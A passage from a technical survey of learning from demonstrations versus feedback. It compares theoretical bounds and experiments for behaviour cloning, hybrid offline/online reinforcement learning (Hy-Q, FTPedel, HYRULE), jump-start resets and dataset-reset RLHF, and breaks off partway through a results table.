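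Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. One case that fits their theorem has 200 possible answers. The true rule accepts 101 of them and a rival rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. Suppose the learner considers two policies, each uniform over the answers that one of the rules accepts. The rival's policy gives the demonstrated answer probability 1/100, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, however many demonstrations there are, and is right 1% of the time. With a more flexible class of policies, maximum likelihood would avoid this error by putting all the probability on the demonstrated answer. But the paper also shows that, even with a class containing every policy that gives only correct answers, maximum likelihood can still fail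 on questions that the demonstrations did not include.

Their own method starts by giving every candidate rule a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight, and then sees a demonstration. It deletes every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer, then doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer. Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was correct.

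The proof is short. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the deleted weight is at least as large as the added weight, and the total never rises above $|\mathcal{R}|$. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, so

$$M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many answers are correct. For $N$ demonstrations drawn at random, the method's gap is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/N$ if the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator falls short of the best value by $\Delta$, the gap has an additional term of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|/N}$.

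The result means that demonstrations can contain enough information even when cloning fails to use it, so the fact that a combined method beats cloning does not prove that feedback was required. The method behind the result is not yet practical for language models because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a direct implementation needs time and memory proportional to the number of candidate rules, which is exponential in the number of parameters.

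For some tasks, no method can learn reliably from correct demonstrations alone. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Under the ordinary rules, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under one exceptional rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never gives answer 1, a learner cannot tell the exceptional rule from an ordinary one, and no strategy can guarantee an error rate below one third on new questions. With feedback, the learner can try answer 1 once, then give it every time if it was correct or always answer 2 if it wasn't.

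This is consistent with the bound of Joshi and colleagues, which permits about $K$ mistakes, one for every question, because $K$ questions give $2^K + 1$ rules. Hanneke and colleagues also find that, when each question has up to $\ell$ correct answers, some tasks that are learnable from demonstrations need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ of them to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, but only about $1/\varepsilon$ correct-or-incorrect marks. With up to three correct answers and a target error rate of 1%, that is a million demonstrations compared with a hundred marks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

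### Where feedback has room to help

Feedback can help most when the expert is suboptimal, because it can close the whole gap between the expert and the best policy. For the expert who opens the ten-step lock in 35% of attempts, that gap is 65 percentage points.

When the expert is stochastic, feedback can help a learner identify which parts of the expert's behavior are worth copying. Foster and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the expert's first move is random and very hard to model. Methods that must choose a policy from the given class need more demonstrations as the complexity of that move grows. A learner that finds out the value of each action in the states it visits can ignore the expert's first move and do well at the second, and the number of episodes it needs does not depend on the first move's complexity. Adding the same values to the recorded demonstrations does not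 help, because the learner needs them in the states it reaches itself. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived.

If the expert is optimal and deterministic, feedback can help only while demonstrations are scarce. The tabular rate implies that cloning alone comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert after about $SH^2/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. With 100 states, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$ out of a maximum total reward of 20, that is about 40,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. With far fewer demonstrations, the clone may never take some of the expert's actions, which also makes it a poor starting point for further learning.

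In states the expert never visits, the value of feedback depends on $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Foster and colleagues show that, when each step has its own rule, asking a deterministic expert for advice in the states the learner reaches replaces the factor $R$ in the cloning bound with $\mu$, up to logarithmic factors. A driver who drifts slightly out of lane can steer back, so $\mu$ is small and advice on how to recover is valuable. In the combination lock, one wrong action loses everything, so $\mu = R$ and advice after the mistake cannot recover the loss.

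## Adding demonstrations to the data of an online learner

A learner that can act in the environment can pool demonstrations with its own episodes and derive a policy from the combined data, instead of copying the demonstrations. Theorists call recordings made before learning starts offline data, and the learner's own episodes online data.

### Matching a teacher without deliberate exploration

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that was safe to run on an autonomous helicopter. The leading algorithms with guarantees at the time, such as E3, steered the learner towards poorly understood states until it had an accurate model of every state it could reach. On a helicopter, some of those states end in a crash. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's project happened when a human pilot was exploring the limits of the flight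 controls and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the reward function and lacks only the transition probabilities. The teacher first performs the task repeatedly. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from these demonstrations, computes the best policy for the estimated model and tries it in the real environment. If the policy earns nearly as much as the teacher did, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the failed attempts to its data, re-estimates the model and tries again. It always follows the policy that is best under its current model and never visits a state just to learn about it.

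The proof that this works rests on a result called the simulation lemma. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities are accurate to within $\xi$ (in total variation distance) on most state-action pairs, and a policy $\pi$ meets any of the other pairs in an episode with probability at most $\eta$. If $\hat V(\pi)$ is the value that the model predicts and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, then

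$$\big|V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)\big| \le H^2 \xi R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate on the pairs that the teacher often visits, so it predicts the teacher's value correctly. The learner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it did choose must look at least as good in the model. If that policy actually does clearly worse than the teacher, the model's estimate of its value was too high. By the lemma, the policy must then have a real chance of visiting pairs where the model is inaccurate, so trying it tends to produce data on those pairs. The model becomes accurate on each pair after a limited number of visits, which limits the number of failures.

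Abbeel and Ng prove a similar result for continuous systems whose next state is a linear function of known features, plus noise. The later data come from whatever policies the learner tried, and could in principle pull the estimate away from the truth. To account for this, they let an adversary choose the later data in the proof. After $N$ demonstrations, the true parameters fit better than any seriously wrong ones by a margin of order $N$, and the chance that later data overturn this margin is exponentially small in $N$.

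All the quantities in the theorem are polynomial, but they are not a practical guide. For the ten-step combination lock and an accuracy of 0.1, the stated number of demonstrations is about $3 \times 10^{15}$, not counting a logarithmic factor. The theorem also guarantees only the teacher's value, which cloning approaches too.

The method can do much better than cloning when the expert makes mistakes. A clone trained on recordings from the expert who opens the lock in 35% of attempts does no better than that expert. A learner that also knows which final state gives the reward can find the successful recordings, plan a route from them and open the lock every time. Abbeel and Ng note that their proof needs an accurate model of only one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, as are bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the right states.

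*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) combines a teacher's demonstrations with the learner's own exploration. The learner reports its expected reward to the teacher.

### Hy-Q: refitting a value function on pooled data

A model of every transition is impractical when the states are images. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, instead estimate the Q-function, $Q^\star_h(s,a)$, which is the total reward from step $h$ onwards if the learner plays $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, starts with an estimate $f$ that is zero everywhere and repeats three steps:

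1. It acts greedily, playing the action with the highest estimate in each state, and records one transition $(s, a, r, s')$ for every step of the horizon.
2. It pools these transitions with all its earlier ones and with the offline data.
3. It refits the estimate by least squares on the whole pool, working backwards from the last step:

$$f_h \leftarrow \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_h} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big(f(s,a) - r - \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)^2$$

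The learner keeps the offline data throughout training, and in the theory there are at least as many offline transitions as online ones. In practice, every update draws a fixed share of its examples from the offline data. If the learner used the offline data only to initialise the estimate, its own experience would gradually outweigh them.

The guarantee requires the function class $\mathcal{F}$ to contain $Q^\star$. The class must also be Bellman complete, which means that whichever function in the class the learner uses for step $h+1$, the correct answer to the regression at step $h$ is in the class too. The offline data must cover some good policy $\pi^e$. Song and colleagues measure this with a transfer coefficient $C$, which compares an estimate's Bellman error (its average mismatch with the regression target) on the states and actions of $\pi^e$ with its error on the offline data. This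 is a weaker requirement than a bounded density ratio. Finally, the environment must have a low bilinear rank $d$, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which an estimate can be wrong about a new policy. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi^e) - V(\pi_t)\big] \lesssim \max\{C, 1\}\, V_{\max} \sqrt{d H^2 T \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}$$

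Hy-Q adds no bonus for rarely tried actions, unlike the optimistic methods that are standard in online learning. To see why it can do without one, let $\hat V_t$ be the value that the current estimate assigns to the start of the episode, and split the loss in two:

$$V(\pi^e) - V(\pi_t) = \big[V(\pi^e) - \hat V_t\big] + \big[\hat V_t - V(\pi_t)\big]$$

The first bracket is large when the estimate undervalues the good policy. This is the dangerous error for an online learner, because it never tries an action that it undervalues and so never collects the data that would correct the error. A bonus prevents the error by inflating the value of unfamiliar actions. Hy-Q prevents it by including the offline data, which contain the good policy's transitions, in every refit. The second bracket is large when the estimate overvalues the learner's own policy. Running the policy exposes that error, and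 the next refit corrects it. The bilinear rank limits how often this can happen.

In the combination lock, a greedy learner with no demonstrations estimates every value as zero and has no data to contradict those estimates. One successful demonstration that includes its reward gives the last correct action an estimated value of 1, and refitting propagates that value back along the path to the first step.

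Song and colleagues use a small example to show why offline data alone are not enough. From the starting state A, the action "left" leads to B, where every action gives a reward of 1, and "right" leads to C, where only one of two actions does. The offline data cover A and B but not C. A learner may go right, since both routes can give a reward of 1, but the data don't show which action to take at C. A single online visit to C reveals this, while more offline data of the same kind never would.

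The main theoretical advantage of Hy-Q is computational. Song and colleagues know of no purely online or purely offline method that needs only least-squares regression under such weak coverage conditions. But Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that Hy-Q's bound on the number of episodes stops improving once $C$ falls below 1. For environments with $d$ linear features, their own worst-case bound without offline data is better than Hy-Q's bound with unlimited offline data by a factor of $d$, but worse by a factor of $H$.

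### What the Hy-Q experiments measured

Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions, in which the learner sees noisy high-dimensional observations instead of the state. They built two offline datasets. The first contained complete runs by an expert who occasionally acted at random, and always did so at the halfway point. A learner that copied this expert exactly would open the lock about 4% of the time. The second contained states from the correct path paired with uniformly random actions, so its actions did not show what the expert would do.

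Hy-Q solved the lock with either dataset, using 500,000 offline samples and at most 25 million online ones. BRIEE, the best online algorithm for this problem, needed five to ten times as many samples in total. Behaviour cloning failed on both datasets. Conservative Q-learning, a purely offline method, succeeded with the expert's runs but failed with the random actions.

The second test used the video game Montezuma's Revenge and recordings from an expert that scored about 6,400 points. The datasets contained 100%, 80% or 50% expert transitions, and the rest came from random play. Hy-Q received 100,000 transitions, while cloning and conservative Q-learning received a million.

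| Method | All expert | 80% expert | 50% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Q | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (an earlier hybrid) | does well | does worse | fails |
| Behaviour cloning | competitive | competitive | does poorly |
| Conservative Q-learning | fails | fails | fails |

With each of the three datasets, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth of the online experience that random network distillation needed. Random network distillation is an online method that rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar screens. Hy-Q's advantage over cloning was clearest when half the data were random, because cloning copies the random behaviour along with the rest, while Hy-Q can use the rewards to tell them apart.

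However, the expert was itself trained with random network distillation, and the comparison doesn't count the experience used to train it. The comparison therefore shows a tenfold reduction in experience for someone who already has the recordings, but not for the whole process.

### When every episode counts

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting where the learner receives a reference policy $\mu$, along with the probability of every action under $\mu$. The learner can run $\mu$ at any time, but every episode counts towards the total, including those that use $\mu$. The reward is at most 1 per step.

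The learner has two obvious options. It can collect data by running $\mu$ and then apply a pessimistic offline method, which takes about $H^3 S C^\star / \varepsilon^2$ episodes for small $\varepsilon$, where $C^\star$ is the single-policy concentrability of $\mu$. Or it can ignore $\mu$ and explore from scratch, which takes about $H^3 S A / \varepsilon^2$. One might expect a mixture of the two to do better, but Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs at least on the order of

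$$\frac{H^3 S \min\{C^\star, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the better of the two simple options is therefore already optimal.

In the hard example, the learner has to find the best of $A$ actions in each of about $HS$ separate situations. The best action is always among the first $K = \min\{C^\star, A\}$, and $\mu$ picks uniformly among those $K$. If there are ten actions and $\mu$ uses four of them, the learner can ignore the other six and needs 60% fewer samples. But because $\mu$ picks the four equally often, its choices don't show which is best, so the learner has to try all four, even if it combines $\mu$ with clever exploration.

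This is an accurate picture of a policy that has narrowed down the options, but not of an expert who knows the answer. The theorem requires $C^\star$ to be at least 2. If $C^\star$ were 1, $\mu$ would itself be optimal and the learner could return it without playing a single episode. The difference is enormous. With 100 states, 20 steps, $C^\star = 2$ and an accuracy of 0.05, the lower bound is on the order of 640 million episodes. The tabular rate for cloning an optimal, deterministic expert implies about 800,000 demonstrations. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

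Xie and colleagues also found a case where a mixture does help. Suppose $\mu$ covers the best policy up to step $h_\star$, with coefficient $C$, and may be useless afterwards. Their algorithm plays $\mu$ for the first $h_\star$ steps and explores from there. Once it has learned the later steps, it collects more data from $\mu$ and learns the earlier ones offline. The total is of order

$$\frac{S\left[H^2 h_\star C + (H - h_\star)^3 A\, C^2\right]}{\varepsilon^2}$$

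If $\mu$ is reliable for 18 of 20 steps, with $C = 2$ and ten actions, the expression in brackets is 14,720, compared with 80,000 for pure online learning. Purely offline learning has no guarantee in this case. The learner could switch to random actions after step 18 to make the coverage coefficient finite, but the coefficient can then grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps.

### When the recordings are free

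Developers often already have recordings and need to collect only new episodes. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano therefore count only the online episodes. They work with linear Markov decision processes, in which every state-action pair has a known vector of $d$ features and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The offline data can come from any source and need not contain complete episodes.

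They ask how many online episodes $T$ the learner must add before the pooled data can separate good policies from bad ones. For each step $h$, they define

$$C_h(T) = \min_{\pi_{\text{exp}}} \max_{\pi} \frac{\|\phi_{\pi,h}\|^2_{(T \Lambda_{\text{exp}} + \Lambda_{\text{off}})^{-1}}}{\max\{(V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi))^2,\ \varepsilon^2\}}$$

The vector $\phi_{\pi,h}$ is the average of the features that $\pi$ encounters. The matrices $\Lambda_{\text{off}}$ and $T\Lambda_{\text{exp}}$ measure how much data the recordings and $T$ episodes of the best exploration policy, respectively, provide in each direction of feature space. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about $\pi$. The denominator is larger for bad policies, which the learner can rule out with less precise estimates. $T$ must be large enough that $C_h(T) \le 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ depends on $d$, $H$ and logarithmic factors.

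When there is one state and a handful of actions, the formula requires $\beta / \max\{g^2, \varepsilon^2\}$ observations of an action whose average reward is $g$ below the best, counting both the recordings and the learner's own trials. An action that is worse by 0.1 needs $100\beta$ observations, so if the recordings contain $60\beta$ of them, the learner has to try it only $40\beta$ more times. Recordings of an expert who always takes the best action reduce the number of trials needed for that action only. The learner needs this many observations because it has to confirm that its policy is near-optimal, not just return a good one.

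Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that their algorithm, FTPedel, needs about the sum of these minimal values of $T$ over the steps, plus a term of order $\varepsilon^{-8/5}$ for learning how to explore. They also prove that for some problems and datasets, no algorithm can improve on the main term by more than factors of $H$.

They then construct a problem that requires both sources. The learner first moves to one of two states, each with three actions. In the first state, the actions are so similar that telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but the recordings contain enough data to do it. In the second, a few tries of each action would be enough, but the recordings show only one of the three.

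| Data used | Result | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | loss of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or more | loss of about 0.1 |
| Online episodes only | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes or more | 10,000 episodes |
| Both | order $1/\varepsilon^{8/5}$ episodes or fewer | about 1,600 episodes |

This is consistent with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues, because in their setting the recordings of the first state would also count toward the learner's sample total.

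### When the recordings miss part of the best policy's path

Li and colleagues proved that combining the two sources can save episodes even when all of them count, provided that the recordings leave something out. Their partial concentrability $C^\star(\sigma)$ ignores the worst-covered pairs, up to a fraction $\sigma$ of the best policy's visits. Apart from logarithms and a minimum amount of data that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, the learner finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy if, for some value of $\sigma$,

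$$K_{\text{on}} + K_{\text{off}} \gtrsim \frac{H^3 S\, C^\star(\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K_{\text{on}} \gtrsim \frac{H^3 S A \min\{H\sigma, 1\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $K_{\text{on}}$ and $K_{\text{off}}$ are the numbers of online and offline episodes. A larger $\sigma$ lowers the first requirement, because the learner can leave out the pairs with the worst coverage, but it raises the second, because the learner has to explore those pairs itself. The algorithm doesn't need to know the best value of $\sigma$.

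The product $H\sigma$ is the average number of left-out pairs that the best policy visits per episode. Suppose a driver's recordings show the usual route but omit a detour that the best policy takes at one junction in 5% of trips. Then $H\sigma = 0.05$. With ten actions and $C^\star(\sigma) = 2$, the learner needs 2 units of data in total, where a unit is $H^3S/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. At least half a unit must be online. Online learning alone needs 10 units, and offline learning alone never succeeds.

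The recordings don't reduce the online data the theorem requires if the best policy always needs something they lack. For the lock recordings that go wrong only at step ten, $C^\star(0.1)$ is 1, but $H\sigma$ is also 1, so the theorem requires as much online data as learning from scratch. A learner that followed the recordings for nine steps would need at most three tries to find the last action. The theorem doesn't capture this reduction because the amount of exploration it requires depends on how often the best policy needs the missing pairs, not on how many there are.

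The algorithm works in three stages. It first estimates how often the recordings visit each state-action pair and how often other policies would. Then it collects new episodes with two exploration policies, one that covers the environment broadly and one that revisits the states and actions in the recordings. The learner doesn't know which states and actions the best policy visits, so the second policy uses the recordings as a stand-in. Finally, the algorithm applies a pessimistic offline method to the pooled data. Li and colleagues show that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. For the ten-step lock with 1,000 online episodes, the bound on the number of iterations for one subproblem is about $7 \times 10^{13}$.

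### Linear models, and the cost of mistakes during learning

Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, extended these reductions in sample size to linear Markov decision processes with two algorithms. RAPPEL explores where the recordings have little data and then learns offline from the pooled data, much like the method of Li and colleagues. It returns a single fixed policy but ignores the reward while exploring, which would be unacceptable when treating patients. HYRULE starts an optimistic online learner with estimates from the recordings and is designed to earn high reward in every episode.

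The analysis divides the state-action space into a part that the recordings cover and a part that they don't. Let $d_{\text{on}}$ be the dimension of the uncovered part, and let $c_{\text{off}}$ measure how thinly the recordings cover the weakest direction of the other part. The regret of HYRULE over $N_{\text{on}}$ episodes, with $N_{\text{off}}$ recordings, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{off}}^2\, d H^3 N_{\text{on}}^2}{N_{\text{off}}}} + \sqrt{d_{\text{on}}\, d H^3 N_{\text{on}}}$$

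The bound holds for every division, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the best one. Without recordings, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{d^2 H^3 N_{\text{on}}}$. With 60 features, if the recordings leave only 6 dimensions uncovered, the second term is about a third of that rate. But if $c_{\text{off}} = 60$, reducing the first term to a tenth of that rate takes 6,000 recordings per online episode. The theorem also requires the numbers of recordings and online episodes to each be of order $d^{13}H^{14}$, which is $10^{27}$ for ten features and ten steps.

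This bound is poorly suited to demonstrations from a single expert. The coefficient $c_{\text{off}}$ depends on how well the data cover every direction in the covered part of the space, including directions that the best policy doesn't use. An expert who always behaves the same way covers few directions, so most of the space counts as uncovered.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, show that a much simpler design is enough. The learner runs an ordinary optimistic online algorithm on the pooled data. If it has to return a final policy, it chooses one pessimistically. With $N_0$ recordings and $N_1$ online episodes, and leaving out factors that depend on the environment and the algorithm,

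$$\text{final loss} \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_1 + N_1}}, \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim \frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_2 + N_1}}$$

and they prove lower bounds of the same order. Each recording is worth $1/C$ of an online episode. If $C = 4$, then 10,000 recordings count as 2,500 episodes, and a learner that plays another 2,500 of its own reduces its final loss or its regret by 29%. Since $C$ is never below 1, a recording is never worth more than an online episode in this bound.

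The coefficient $C_1$ is small if the recordings contain a lot of information about the optimal policy, and $C_2$ is small if they contain a lot about the suboptimal ones. An online learner loses reward mainly by trying options that turn out to be bad, and it can skip some of those trials if the recordings include someone else's bad choices. Demonstrations from a perfect expert therefore have the smallest possible $C_1$ and a very large $C_2$, so they improve the guarantee for the final policy but hardly change the one for regret.

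This is odd, because a learner that simply copied a perfect expert would have almost no regret. Copying assumes the expert's actions are good, whereas the pooled learner uses the recordings only as information about the environment and still has to rule out the alternatives. Pooling is safer if the expert might be bad, but if the expert is known to be good, it ignores the most useful thing we know. Even for the final policy, the pooled learner's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, while the loss from cloning an optimal, deterministic expert shrinks like $1/N_0$.

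### Recordings without reward labels

Most of these theorems assume that the recordings include rewards, which demonstrations usually don't.

| Result | Episodes that count | Contents of the recordings | Does it apply to demonstrations without rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | all | states and actions | yes, if the learner knows the reward function |
| Song and colleagues, Hy-Q | all | transitions with rewards | no |
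| Xie and colleagues | all | none; the learner runs a reference policy and sees the rewards | only indirectly, with a cloned policy as the reference |
| Wagenmaker and Pacchiano | online only | transitions with rewards | no |
| Li and colleagues | all, with a separate minimum for online | states and actions | yes, if the learner receives the reward function after exploring |
| Tan and colleagues, RAPPEL | all | episodes with rewards | yes, on the same condition |
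| Tan and colleagues, HYRULE | online regret | episodes with rewards | no |
| Huang and colleagues | final loss or online regret | episodes with rewards | no |

Hy-Q needs reward labels because its regression target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Methods that accept unlabelled demonstrations use them to estimate transition probabilities or to decide where to explore, and fill in the rewards from a known function. In small, finite environments, the missing labels often matter little. Xie and colleagues assume that rewards are deterministic, and remark that random rewards would change little because the transitions are the hard part to learn.

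Demonstrations without reward labels can be labelled if someone can compute the reward of each recorded step, as in a game with a score or a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check. The rewards can't be computed this way when the only feedback is a person's judgement of which of two responses is better. None of these theorems covers that case, since they all assume numerical rewards.

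The results that accept unlabelled demonstrations are of little use for text generation. They reduce the data needed to learn the transitions, which are already known for a language model. If the reward function were also known, as these theorems assume, the model would need no data, only enough computation to find a response with a high reward. In text generation, the model has to learn which responses earn a reward, and a labelled demonstration supplies one example. That example can help a great deal if the model would almost never have produced such a response by itself, as with the one successful recording of the lock.

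## Starting exploration from states the expert visited

A demonstration records intermediate states as well as actions, and a learner can start from those states. Resetting to one of them starts an episode partway along the expert's path instead of at the first step. In a simulator, this means loading a saved state. For a language model, it means providing the prompt and the beginning of the expert's response, then letting the model continue.

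### Opening the lock backwards

In the ten-step combination lock with four actions per step, suppose the learner finds out only whether the lock opened. If the learner is reset to the correct path with one step to go, a random action opens the lock one time in four, so it finds the last action after four tries on average. It then starts with two steps to go and tries actions at step nine, following each with the action it just learned, so one attempt in four succeeds again. Working back to the first step this way takes $A \cdot H = 40$ episodes on average, while random play from the first step takes $A^H$, or about a million.

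Random tries can be unlucky, so the learner needs more of them to succeed with high probability. With 19 tries at each step, or 190 in total, it finds all ten actions with probability at least 95%. In general, about $AH\log(H/\delta)$ episodes are enough to succeed with probability $1-\delta$.

When an episode that starts at the first step fails, any of the ten actions could be the wrong one, but if the learner starts at a later state and already knows every action after its first, only that first action could be wrong. A learner that sees dead ends can also tell which action was wrong, without a demonstration.

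Copying still requires less exploration if the demonstration is perfect, but resetting to the recorded states is more useful when those states are better than the recorded actions. One dataset in the Hy-Q experiments paired states from the correct path of a 100-step lock with random actions, and cloning failed on it. A learner that could reset to those states and recognise them would need about 1,000 episodes on average, ten for each step.

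If the expert's mistakes lead off the path, the recorded states also become less useful as starting points. When the expert is right 90% of the time at each step, only 39% of the recordings are still on the path at step ten. A learner that resets to a randomly chosen recording needs about ten tries to find the last action. It needs about 67 episodes to solve the whole lock, compared with about three for running the clone until it succeeds.

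### Practising where a good policy would go

The theory behind resets rests on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, now called the performance difference lemma. Let $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the total reward from step $h$ onwards if the learner plays $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy $\pi$. For deterministic policies,

$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi^\star}}\Big[Q^{\pi}_h\big(s,\pi^\star(s)\big) - Q^{\pi}_h\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\Big]$$

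The expectation is over the states the best policy visits, not those the learner visits. A learner that can practise in the best policy's states can therefore treat a long task as a series of one-step choices, but it is hard to know which states those are. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a list of results on Langford's website, describes the 2002 method as a reduction of reinforcement learning to regression, given an oracle for the best policy's state distribution. Demonstrations are a practical substitute for this oracle.

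Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003), in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, assume a "baseline distribution", a rough estimate of how often a good policy visits each state. Their algorithm works like the backward procedure for the lock. It chooses a rule for the last step that does well in the baseline states, fixes that rule, and moves back one step. They demonstrate it on a two-legged walking robot and on balancing two poles, among other tasks.

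A physical robot cannot jump to a saved state. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by letting an existing policy, the guide, play the first part of each episode. The learner then takes over. Once the combination performs well enough, the guide hands over earlier, until the learner plays the whole episode. The guide can be a cloned policy, and it needs to be good only at reaching useful states. If $d^{g}_h$ is the guide's state distribution at step $h$, the analysis assumes that $d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)/d_h^{g}(s) \le C$ in every state. This limits only the state ratio, so the guide's actions in those states can be arbitrarily bad. (The condition also works for features of the state, if the features contain everything that matters for choosing actions.)

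The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma. Replacing the best policy's action with the best available action can only increase each term, and replacing the best policy's states with the guide's costs at most a factor of $C$:

$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi) \le C \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{g}}\Big[\max_a Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_h\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right is the loss in a contextual bandit, because the learner has already fixed its later actions. With a suitable bandit algorithm, the total loss after $T$ episodes is of order $C H^{5/2} S^{1/2} A / T^{1/2}$, where $S$ can be taken as the largest number of states that the guide visits at any one step. For the ten-step lock with a perfect guide and an accuracy of 0.1, this bound implies about 160 million episodes, ignoring constants, which is more than random play needs. The bound becomes useful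 for longer locks. With 20 steps, it implies about 5 billion episodes, while random play needs about 1.1 trillion.

Uchendu and colleagues contrast this with a lower bound of $2^H$ episodes, on a lock with two actions per step, for simple methods that act at random until they first see a reward. They acknowledge that exploration bonuses also avoid needing exponentially many episodes, but bonuses need estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks.

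In their experiments, a simulated robot arm learned from camera images to lift either any object or one particular object, with up to 100,000 steps of online training. The table shows success rates for the smallest and largest numbers of demonstrations. QT-Opt and AW-Opt are reinforcement learning methods that also had access to the demonstrations.

| Method | Any object, 20 demonstrations | Any object, 20,000 | Particular object, 20 | Particular object, 20,000 |
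|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19% | 92% | 5% | 48% |
| QT-Opt | 0% | 93% | 29% | 27% |
| AW-Opt | 33% | 93% | 44% | 55% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, gradual handover | 91% | 95% | 54% | 55% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, random handover | 89% | 94% | 53% | 56% |

The guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce. Moving the handover back gradually gave about the same final result as handing over at a random step, although the gradual version learned faster early on. Starting in good states seems to matter more than visiting them in a particular order.

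In text generation, the weaker assumption helps little unless the model generalises across prefixes, because a guide that produces all the good prefixes must already produce every good token except the last.

### Resets when people compare responses

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, apply resets to models trained on preferences. They first fit a reward model to $M$ comparisons between responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. During reinforcement learning, they pick a stored response, cut it at a random point and let the current model finish it. The reward model scores the result, and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one. With $N$ completions for each of $T$ updates, their bound is

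$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) \lesssim \Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{TR}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}\Big)\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{M}} + H r_{\max}\sqrt{C_{\text{ST}}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{H^{3/2} r_{\max}\log C_{\text{ST}}}{\sqrt{T}} + \lambda H \log C_{\text{ST}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. The finite class $\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true reward, and the finite class $\mathcal{F}$ must contain the value functions that arise in training. $C_{\text{TR}}$ and $C_{\text{ST}}$ are the largest ratios between a good target policy and the fine-tuned model, for whole responses and for state-action pairs respectively. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest such ratio for any policy within a certain KL distance of the fine-tuned model.

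Resets reduce only the term that contains $N$, which is the error in estimating how good each partial response is. The term that contains $M$ comes from the reward model, and starting in a better state doesn't make the reward model more accurate on responses unlike those that people compared. This term includes a factor $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. This factor is about 5 if total rewards are at most 1, and about 150 if they reach 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$, so it rises almost 900-fold, because labels give little information about the size of a reward gap when one response nearly always wins.

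$C_{\text{near}}$ is also, in effect, a global coverage condition. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the theorem sets the KL distance to $108 H^4 r_{\max}^3 \log^3 C_{\text{ST}}/\varepsilon^3$. For 53-token responses, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\log C_{\text{ST}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $8.5 \times 10^{11}$ per token. If the fine-tuned model gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion, no policy can be more than 21 per token away from it, so the condition covers every possible policy.

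Chang and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each of the model's summaries with one a person had written.

| Training method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
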